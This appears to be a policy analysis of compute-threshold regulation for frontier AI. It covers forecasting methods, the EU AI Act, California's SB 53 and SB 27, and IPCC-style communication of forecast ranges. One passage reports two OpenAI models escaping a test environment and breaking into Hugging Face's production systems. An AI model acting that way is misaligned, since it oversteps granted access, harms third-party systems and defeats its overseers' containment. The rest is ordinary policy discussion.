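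A compute slowdown would also be hard to detect. If the horizon's doubling time rose from seven months to 14, the horizon after one year would be below the old trend by a factor of 1.8. The gap would take almost three years to reach a factor of 5.5, which is the ratio of the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 to its central estimate. Averaging across several models would help only partly, because estimates based on the same tasks share some errors.

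Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

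In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. A model that can finish a month-long programming job with a checkable result may therefore be much worse at a month-long research project. Forecasters should say which kind of task a milestone refers to.

### A backtest of six methods

Whitfill and colleagues couldn't have backtested their main claim on this data, because it contains no compute slowdown. Pimpale and colleagues did test how well training compute predicts benchmark scores, and compared it with a much simpler predictor, the model's release date.

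They sorted 38 models by date into four groups and predicted each group's scores from the groups before it. The two-step methods first predict general ability, measured either by Elo, a rating based on which of two answers people prefer, or by PC-1, a single number that captures what a model's results on different benchmarks have in common.

The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

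| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute on both two-step routes and slightly worse on the direct one. Few models counted as the best of their period, so the smaller differences mean little. In a separate test on all 38 models, compute predicted scores better than release date, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6. That makes sense, because large and small models can be released in the same month.

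Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available. The 33-point gap is more than three times the method's error in the backtest. A capability forecast should therefore specify how much effort people put into getting the most out of the model.

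Release date probably did well for the best models because it is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms. But this works only while compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving as they did during the test. If compute growth halved, a forecast based on release date wouldn't change. The backtest can't reveal this weakness because compute grew rapidly throughout.

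Comparing developers might provide a better test. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the time horizon should grow more slowly at companies whose research compute grows more slowly. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, which would hide some of the effect, so the cleanest comparison would be between companies at the frontier. That comparison would require them to disclose their research compute as well as the size of their final training runs.

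## The laws of Europe and the United States: choosing a threshold that survives a wrong forecast

Legislators have to write a compute threshold into law while forecasters still disagree about how large training runs will get and how fast algorithms will improve. The threshold will probably be wrong before long. How much that matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses it and how quickly it can be changed.

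### What the laws do with compute

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can therefore correct a badly placed threshold one model at a time, by exempting models above it or designating models below it.

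A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. The second condition matters more because the largest clusters can now reach 10^25 FLOP very quickly. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would need less than five hours. If a developer waited until its model crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the run could by then have used more compute than Grok 4's training. But developers reserve chips well in advance, so they normally know before training starts that a model will cross the threshold.

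Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes. The Commission does this through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act itself. The delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that it can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover.

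California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties are mostly paperwork, such as publishing a safety framework. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has the same transparency requirements, and Illinois's SB 315 adds third-party audits, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

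SB 53 is harder to adjust than the EU's rule. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass into law. If that takes a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls 3.5x annually, a threshold that was right when recommended would be 3.5 times too high when it took effect.

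The US federal government has issued two policies with compute thresholds, and neither remains in effect. A 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP and on data centres capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, would have controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of private models at or above 10^26 FLOP. It exempted private models less powerful than the best model with public weights, so the exemption would have widened as public models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. An administration can issue or withdraw rules like these quickly, which makes it hard for an agency to hire staff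 to implement them.

### Anthropic, David Sacks and a factor of ten

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might leave out some powerful models. By June 2026, it wanted a threshold ten times lower. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, let outside evaluators examine them and publish a risk report every six months.

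The company had changed its view of the danger as well as its view of compute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency laws made sense while nobody knew what form the risks would take, because detailed rules might have missed the real ones. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview ended that period, and he now wants frontier models to go through mandatory testing, as aircraft do.

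In December, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reports that he also said relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If he is right, the incident shows that models below the threshold can be dangerous. But Anthropic can't see OpenAI's training data, so McCandlish is presumably inferring how much compute those models took.

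David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October he posted on X that a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, had some ideas that might be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said the 10^25 threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

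The factor of 100 is misleading. The largest known training run is 5 × 10^26, and if most of Anthropic's models are below 10^26, many of the best models in the world are less than ten times above the proposed threshold and would be exempt from a rule set at 10^26.

Sacks is right that a company no longer has to be large to use 10^25 FLOP. An H100 bought for $36,000 and used for four years costs about a dollar an hour before electricity. At the speed Epoch AI assumes, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $6 million. If chips become 35% more cost-effective each year, that price falls below $2 million by the end of 2030. A threshold based only on 10^25 FLOP would then apply to a great many start-ups.

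But under Anthropic's framework, a start-up that spent $6 million on a training run would be exempt until it had very large revenue or a very large research budget. The revenue limit is also higher than the $100 million given as an example in Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Sacks's objection is therefore much weaker against the framework, although the draft bill he criticised may differ from it.

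His "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because the framework adjusts the $500 million only for inflation, while AI revenue is growing far faster than prices. In a few years, many ordinary software companies may earn that much from products that use AI, and some will train their own models. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, which would help if the agency had the power to raise the limit.

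The two sides also disagree about motive. Sacks suspects large developers of seeking rules that keep competitors out. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. A spending condition makes this dispute easier to judge without knowing anyone's motives, because we can look at who would have to comply.

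### Adding the developer's spending

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply a stricter version of the same idea in California. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December 2026. It would cover developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier research in the past year. From April 2027, they could devote only a limited share of their compute to frontier research. They would also have to wait a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the waiting period.

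Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry about its 10^25 threshold. Both limits apply only to models above the threshold, so a company could do its automated research with models below it. They think a new model below 10^25 can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could still use during a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

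The spending test has the same loophole. Only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might avoid the cap by moving work to smaller models. Developers could also choose how to count operations, and independent checks of their reported compute wouldn't start until October 2028.

Developers wouldn't shrink a model to avoid SB 53's paperwork, but a cap on research could cost a developer billions of dollars, which makes it worthwhile to stay just below the threshold. A forecast fitted to past training runs, when crossing a threshold cost almost nothing, will therefore overestimate how many models exceed a threshold with heavy consequences.

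A spending condition can also miss capable developers that spend little. Even counting staff pay as well as research compute, Z.ai and MiniMax probably spent well below $1 billion. If followers can copy what worked for the leaders, some of the models a regulator most wants to examine may come from companies like these.

### Choosing by regret

In robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-range planning, analysts start with a set of possible rules and test each one against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. The usual way to choose a threshold is to agree on a forecast first and then pick the rule that suits it best.

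One way to compare the results is by regret, the extra cost of having chosen a rule that wasn't the best for the future that arrived:

regret = cost of the rule in a given future − cost of the best available rule in that future

A cautious legislature can choose the rule whose worst regret across all the futures is smallest. It doesn't need to assign probabilities to the futures, which is useful because nobody can say with much confidence how likely a return to large runs is.

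As an example, suppose that an ability that worries regulators takes 10^26 FLOP in late 2026, and consider three versions of 2028.

| Future | Largest run in 2028 | Compute needed for the ability | New models with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs resume because algorithms stop improving | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 48 |
| Plateau, with algorithms improving about 3x a year | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 48 |
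| Rapid algorithmic progress of 10x a year | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 112 |

The counts are based on illustrative assumptions. There are 16 new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, in line with the GovAI forecast. There are 32 in the next order of magnitude down and 64 in the one after that, to allow for obscure models that researchers tend to miss. Large developers train 12 of the models at each level.

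A model is "missed" if it has the ability but the rule doesn't cover it, and "needless" if the rule covers it but it lacks the ability.

| Rule | Large runs resume | Plateau | Rapid algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^25 FLOP | 64 needless | no errors | 64 missed |
| Fixed 10^26 FLOP | no errors | 32 missed | 96 missed |
| A tenth of the largest run | 32 missed | 32 missed | 96 missed |
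| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | 24 missed, 12 needless | 24 missed | 88 missed |

An official who expected large runs to resume would choose a threshold of 10^26. That would be exactly right if they did, but in a plateau it would miss two thirds of the models that matter. An official who expected a plateau would choose 10^25, and could impose duties on 64 models for no benefit if the forecast was wrong.

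Covering a model helps a regulator only if somebody examines it. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan. METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks. If an examination takes four people that long, it uses about one person's working year, so the unit could examine at most 36 models a year if its staff did nothing else. We assume that it starts with the largest models, and we count any capable model it doesn't reach as missed.

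The next table shows how many models each rule covers in each future, in the same order as before, and each rule's worst regret. The last three columns differ in how much a missed model counts compared with one covered needlessly.

| Rule | Models covered | Worst regret, equal weight | Missed counts 3x | Missed counts 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^25 FLOP | 112, 48, 48 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Fixed 10^26 FLOP | 48, 16, 16 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
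| A tenth of the largest run | 16, 16, 16 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | 36, 24, 24 | 24 | 48 | 132 |

For example, if large runs resume and a missed model counts three times, the spending rule's loss is 24 × 3 + 12 = 84. The best rule in that future is the fixed 10^26 threshold. It covers all 48 capable models, but the unit has no time for 12 of them, so its loss is 12 × 3 = 36. The spending rule's regret is therefore 84 − 36 = 48.

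Much of the argument between Anthropic and Sacks is about these weights. If missing a capable model is no worse than burdening a harmless one, the 10^26 threshold has the smallest worst-case regret. If it is 1.5 to 4.3 times as bad, the spending rule does, and if it is ten times as bad, the fixed 10^25 threshold does.

With unlimited staff, the spending rule would win only between 1.5 and 2.2. It does better when the evaluation unit is small, because the unit couldn't examine all the extra models that a fixed 10^25 threshold brings in, so covering them is worth less. The result is fairly fragile. If large developers train 10 models at each level instead of 12, the range in which the spending rule wins shrinks to between 2.5 and 3.4.

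The frontier-relative rule never does better than the fixed 10^26 threshold here. Its advantage is a steady workload, which the score doesn't measure. An agency with a fixed budget might reasonably accept some extra regret to know how many people to hire.

Regret also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the future in which large runs resume, the fixed 10^25 rule would have no regret and would be the best choice at any weight. One far-fetched future can therefore decide the outcome, and an analyst can add one to get the answer they want. A real study would use thousands of futures with different growth rates, numbers of developers and rates of algorithmic progress, and would report which futures make each rule fail.

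### Should governments drop compute thresholds?

If algorithms improve rapidly, all four rules miss more than half of the models that matter, which is a good reason to doubt any rule based on the size of a training run.

Caputo made a similar argument in January 2025. Nearly all the laws he looked at assumed that larger pre-training runs produce more capable models, which let governments watch just a few big companies. If progress comes from reasoning and other methods instead, many more companies can reach the frontier in ways regulators aren't watching, and the laws would become less effective just as the risks increased. Caputo also expects the EU's threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs some cut-off to decide where to look. The Commission's later guidelines address part of his objection by counting post-training compute, but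 they can't account for better algorithms.

There are several alternatives. Caputo would rely more on transparency and monitor other inputs, including data, algorithmic innovation and the compute used to run models. Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, and the EU's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). By November, Amodei was also calling for evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through these proposals one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

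Liability has the great advantage of needing no forecast, since a court can look at the harm itself. But it applies only after the harm is done, and a small company couldn't pay for a very large one. Under the other proposals, agencies would still need some way to decide which companies should host evaluators or report their research, because no agency has the staff to examine every company.

Heim and Koessler's 2024 case for using compute as a first filter still holds up here. A filter should miss as few dangerous models as possible, and many false alarms are acceptable if each one imposes little burden. Suppose that crossing 10^25 FLOP only obliged a developer to send a short notice and some test results, at a tenth of the burden of the full duties. The worst regret of the fixed 10^25 rule would fall from 64 to 6.4. It would then beat the other three rules even if missing a capable model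 were only half as bad as imposing the full duties on a harmless one.

Cheap notices would also address most of Sacks's objection, because a start-up that spent $6 million on training could probably afford to file one. The expensive duties would depend on the test results. Anthropic's framework already allows for a threshold based on capabilities if the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

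A filter that takes less work to apply still misses models below its threshold. In the rapid-progress future, 64 capable models are under 10^25 FLOP, and lowering the threshold to 10^24 would bring the total covered to 112 a year, three times what the evaluation unit could examine. The EU's power to designate individual models is more useful for these smaller models, provided that somebody is testing them and can warn regulators.

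### When to reopen the number

Anthropic's framework and SB 53 both provide for yearly reviews. A fixed date makes it harder for a busy agency to put off the review, but a lot can change in a year.

A law can add triggers that start a review early when an observed value falls outside the forecasters' range. For that to work, the forecasters have to publish a range for something the agency can measure, and the law has to specify in advance which values trigger an early review.

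The number of models above the threshold could be used to decide when to review it. If developers had to report which of their models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a total outside Kumar and Manning's forecast range of 12 to 38 at the end of 2026 would prompt a review.

The size of the largest run is another. Because it grows in jumps, the trigger has to allow for long gaps between records. A trigger set at fifteen months without a new record would not have gone off during the fourteen-month gap before Grok-3, but would have gone off in October 2026, fifteen months after Grok 4. Californian officials could then have asked whether 10^26 still covered the models they cared about, two months before McCandlish revealed that it missed most of Anthropic's.

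Both of these triggers can fail when algorithms improve quickly. In the example above, a fixed 10^25 threshold covers 48 models in both the plateau and the rapid-progress scenario, and the largest run is the same size in both. The rule works perfectly in the plateau but misses 64 models under rapid progress, and an agency that watched only the number of covered models and the size of the largest run couldn't tell which scenario it was in.

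At least one trigger therefore has to depend on models below the threshold. Every few months, testers could check whether any of the best models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has an ability on an agreed list. One clear pass would be enough to start a review. Testing would be fairly easy for models with public weights, but an agency would need access to the rest, and their developers may not have any duties yet.

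Triggers also produce false alarms. Even when the forecasters have got everything right, the outcome falls outside a 90% interval one time in ten. With three independent indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm at each check is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Using 98% intervals would reduce it to 6%, but real changes would be noticed later. A false alarm takes only some staff time, so a legislature can probably tolerate quite a few.

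That is true only if the trigger starts a review and doesn't change the threshold by itself. The frontier-relative rule changes the threshold automatically, so if the largest run so far were 10^27 FLOP, a single new run of 10^28 would raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. The duties attached to every model between those two thresholds would end immediately, although none of the models had become less capable.

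There also has to be a way to change the threshold after a review. The Commission could do so by delegated act within months, while California's Department of Technology would have to wait for the legislature. The legislature could shorten that wait by letting the department set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with a deadline for deciding once a trigger is met.

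## Climate and AI assessments: how to state a forecast range to policymakers

Officials can misread a sound forecast if it states probabilities only in words. When a forecaster writes that somebody will "probably" train a model above 10^27 FLOP next year, one reader may take that to mean a 55% chance and another a 90% chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to prevent such misunderstandings with a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, and psychologists have tested how well it works.

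### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tie seven phrases to probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

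Some of the ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 99% chance is both "likely" and "virtually certain", and an official learns very little from "likely" alone. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution when there is enough information. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows.

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Confidence is different from probability, so we can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A forecaster might give the same 50% chance that a 10^27 model will have some new ability, but have very low confidence in that estimate.

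Mastrandrea and colleagues define six levels of knowledge and say how to state a finding at each. The examples in the last column apply these levels to compute forecasts.

| What the authors know | What they should report | Compute example |
|---|---|---|
| Not even the direction | Evidence and agreement | Whether AI-run research will make training runs larger or smaller |
| The direction | Confidence, if possible | The compute needed for a dangerous ability will fall |
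| The order of magnitude | Confidence, including in the main assumptions | The largest training run of 2030 |
| A range | The chance of values inside and outside it, if possible | The number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 |
| The probability of an event | That probability | A crossing of 10^27 by a given date |
| A full distribution | Percentiles and extreme outcomes | The world's stock of AI chips a year from now |

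Some forecasters would place some of these examples a level higher or lower. But a single report can easily need four or five levels, and giving every number the same kind of range would make the weakest estimates seem as reliable as the rest.

Experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, and groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each member write down an estimate before the group's discussion starts.

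The IPCC uses scenarios for the parts of the future that it doesn't try to predict. A Climate Access guide to the panel's reports defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on consistent assumptions about its main driving forces. The Fifth Assessment Report gave a "likely" range of warming by the end of the century for each of four scenarios, from 0.3–1.7 °C in the lowest to 2.6–4.8 °C in the highest. Each range assumes that its scenario happens, and the report didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves.

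That makes some sense for climate, because future emissions depend heavily on what the governments reading the report decide to do. It makes less sense for AI investment. A European regulator can't decide whether American investors will pay for a $200 billion cluster, so it needs to know how likely they are to do so.

### How readers understand the words

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked people to assign numbers to the probability phrases in 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Some participants saw only the sentences, and some could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* reports that people's answers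 differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions even when they could look them up. Answers were closer to the definitions when the sentences included the numbers.

Budescu and colleagues later repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of participants understood the intended meaning from words alone, and 40% did when numbers followed the words in brackets.

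The error could matter a good deal for compute thresholds. Suppose forecasters call it "very unlikely" that any model below 10^25 FLOP has a dangerous ability, meaning a chance under 10%. An official who reads that as 30% may ask for a much lower threshold than the evidence supports. With "very likely", readers underestimate the chance and may prepare too little. These studies were of the general public, so specialist officials may interpret the terms more accurately.

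Budescu has also proposed letting authors narrow the range a phrase stands for when they have good data. In his example, from a note published by the IPCC (2016), "likely" means 60–85% by default, but authors could write "likely (65–75%)".

### Does a range cost the forecaster trust?

Forecasters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) used five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether that fear is justified.

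In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
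|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning reduced trust in both the number and its source, while the small drop with the range was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with about 880 people, varied the width of the range. Halving or doubling the width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers had nothing to compare the range with, so they probably couldn't tell whether it was wide. A forecast with a three-year range should therefore explain what those three years mean for the reader's decision.

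The third experiment, with about 1,200 participants, compared eight ways of reporting a fall in unemployment. Giving a central figure of 116,000 with a wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000, didn't significantly reduce trust in the number. Giving the same range without the central figure reduced trust. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't affect trust, but it didn't make people notice more uncertainty either.

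For the fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used a national sample of about 1,050 people and a more divisive subject, migration. Again, only an explicit verbal warning of uncertainty significantly reduced trust in the number. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

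Across the four experiments, numerical ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while verbal warnings lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. The last experiment ran in a news story on the BBC website in October 2019, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

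However, the verbal warnings were vaguer than the ranges, so people may have objected to the missing information more than to the verbal format. The experiments also used facts about the present, and people may react differently to forecasts. The results are still fairly good evidence against hiding a range to protect one's credibility, and they support giving a central figure with it.

### The International AI Safety Report on 2030

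The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments use as a summary of the science. Its chapter on capabilities by 2030 presents four scenarios, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. For example, stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960, and accelerating progress would resemble DNA sequencing after 2000.

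Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, give none of them a probability, and write that there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. On the IPCC's scale, that is low agreement, and reporting it is more honest than giving each scenario a 25% chance. Officials can use scenarios of this kind to check whether a plan would work in very different futures. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, officials across the British government have made wide use of an earlier set. But these scenarios, like Epoch AI's, don't include the odds an agency needs to decide how many evaluators to hire.

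The compute figures are harder to defend. The chapter's summary projects that the compute of the largest models will grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. The main text extends the 5x trend to 2030 and gets about 3,000-fold growth. A technical supplement puts the increase since GPT-4 at 10,000-fold if existing trends continue.

| Starting point | Increase by 2030 | Largest run in 2030 |
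|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 125x | 6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3,000x | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000x | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |

We chose Grok 4 as the starting point for the first two rows because Bengio and colleagues refer only to models "today". At 5x a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, which may be how the two figures arose. A policymaker who reads only the summary would conclude that nobody will pass 10^29 FLOP by 2030, while one who reads the main text would expect someone to pass it about 20 months before 2030. The IPCC asks its authors for a "traceable account" of how they reached each finding, and writing one here would probably have exposed the mismatch.

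The chapter presents its projection of task length better, because readers can see what the projection depends on. Bengio and colleagues state the condition (the trend continues), the success rate (80%) and the kind of work (well-specified software tasks), and they warn that real projects are messier. They don't say how likely the trend is to continue.

### Where ranges go wrong

The most common fault is quoting only the median. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 75% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems correctly by 2030. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts the best score at 88% in 2026, on a set that also includes harder problems. The forecast was clearly too slow, but without the rest of the distribution we can't tell how badly the experts did. If they had given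 a 20% chance of such a high score by 2026, this was an ordinary surprise, but if they had given it 1%, officials should trust their other forecasts much less.

Forecasters also face a risk. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when the media report very uncertain estimates as definite facts.

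Readers can mistake a range across scenarios for a prediction interval. If a report shortened Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 to "between 61 and 528 models", many readers would assume that the true number will almost certainly fall in that range. Combining the four climate scenarios into a "likely" warming of 0.3–4.8 °C would mislead readers in the same way.

People also drop a range's conditions when they repeat it. Bengio and colleagues write that if algorithmic progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Their upper bound is 6x a year, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of almost 1,300 over four years. The 10-to-100 range corresponds to 1.8x to 3.2x a year, near the lower end and middle of the 2x to 6x range they cite. An official who planned for a hundredfold fall in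 required compute as the worst case would set a threshold 13 times too high if progress continued at 6x a year.

An average can hide a disagreement that matters. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances into two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues rightly report both figures, since the average, 14%, matches neither group's median. An agency that prepares for any risk above 10% would act on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters', so it should find out why they disagree. One lead from the study is that estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects.

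A table with one number per scenario can leave out much of the disagreement among experts. The UN panel describes a large survey about AI and the economy in which the median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2% a year, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was within scenarios, because experts who assumed the same AI progress still disagreed about how the economy would absorb it.

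### A model briefing on 10^27 FLOP

The following briefing shows how a forecaster might avoid these faults. Its probabilities and dates are illustrative.

> **When will the first model above 10^27 FLOP become publicly known? (December 2026, illustrative numbers)** Our central estimate is October 2027. We see an 80% chance that it will happen between April 2027 and March 2030, a 10% chance that it will happen earlier and a 10% chance that it will happen later. The chance by the end of 2027 is 63%. Our confidence is low because developers disclose little about their plans. We count all training compute, including post-training, and use the developer's statement or, if there is none, Epoch AI's central estimate. We assume that no government limits the size of training runs and that chip supplies aren't seriously disrupted. Somebody may already have trained such a model in secret. The forecast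 depends most on whether a leading developer returns to much larger runs in 2027, and we put the chance of that at 75%. If it were 50%, our central estimate would be May 2028, and the chance by the end of 2027 would be 42%. We would forecast an earlier date if a developer confirmed that it had started a run of this size, and a later one if several developers agreed to a long pause or the next flagship models again took less than 10^26 FLOP. The agency must decide when to be ready to examine such a model. We recommend agreeing on access with the main developers by March 2027, and leasing a permanent laboratory only after a developer confirms a run.

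The numbers come from a mixture of two scenarios. If developers return to large runs, the date follows a bell curve centred on the start of September 2027, with a standard deviation of four months. If they don't, the curve is centred on the start of January 2030, with a standard deviation of nine months. Because the forecast has two peaks, a chart should accompany the text.

The September date allows eight months for a run to finish and become public if it starts in January, as Anthropic's postponed run should. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help improve later ones. The wait might not delay training, but if it delayed every large run by three months, the central estimate would move to January 2028 and the chance of a crossing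 by the end of 2027 would fall to 45%.

The IPCC's phrases would hide most of these changes. Chances of 63%, 45% and 42% are all "about as likely as not", so an official who saw only the words wouldn't know that the forecast had moved by up to 21 percentage points.

Strictly, the IPCC's guidance wouldn't allow the 63%, since authors should have high confidence before they give an event's probability. That suits a panel that publishes every few years and has decades of data. An agency that must set a budget this winter has to act on some probability, and if the forecasters don't supply one, officials will have to guess. It seems better to give the number, label it as low confidence and show how much it changes when the main assumption does.

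### Is a wide range an excuse to do nothing?

An official could read "April 2027 to March 2030" and conclude that there is no hurry. People could also quote only the date that suits them, such as March 2030 for a company that opposes new rules or April 2027 for a campaigner who wants them.

Forecasters can reduce the first problem by stating which action each end of the range supports. In the briefing, the early end justifies negotiating access agreements, which are cheap but take time to arrange. The late end is a reason not to lease a laboratory that could stand empty for three years.

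Early preparation is worthwhile if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss from being unprepared, exceeds its cost. The mixture gives a 17% chance of a crossing before June 2027, so early agreements are worthwhile if the loss would be more than about six times their cost. If the chance that large runs return is only 50%, the chance of a crossing before June 2027 falls to 11%, and the loss would have to be more than about nine times the cost. An agency that expects the loss to be twenty times the cost should go ahead in either case, without waiting for forecasters to agree.

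Aid agencies already work this way. The UN panel describes programmes that use weather data, satellite images and crop conditions to forecast food shortages, then provide cash or food before families run out of ways to cope. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that acting on these warnings can improve people's diets and reduce skipped meals and forced sales of belongings.

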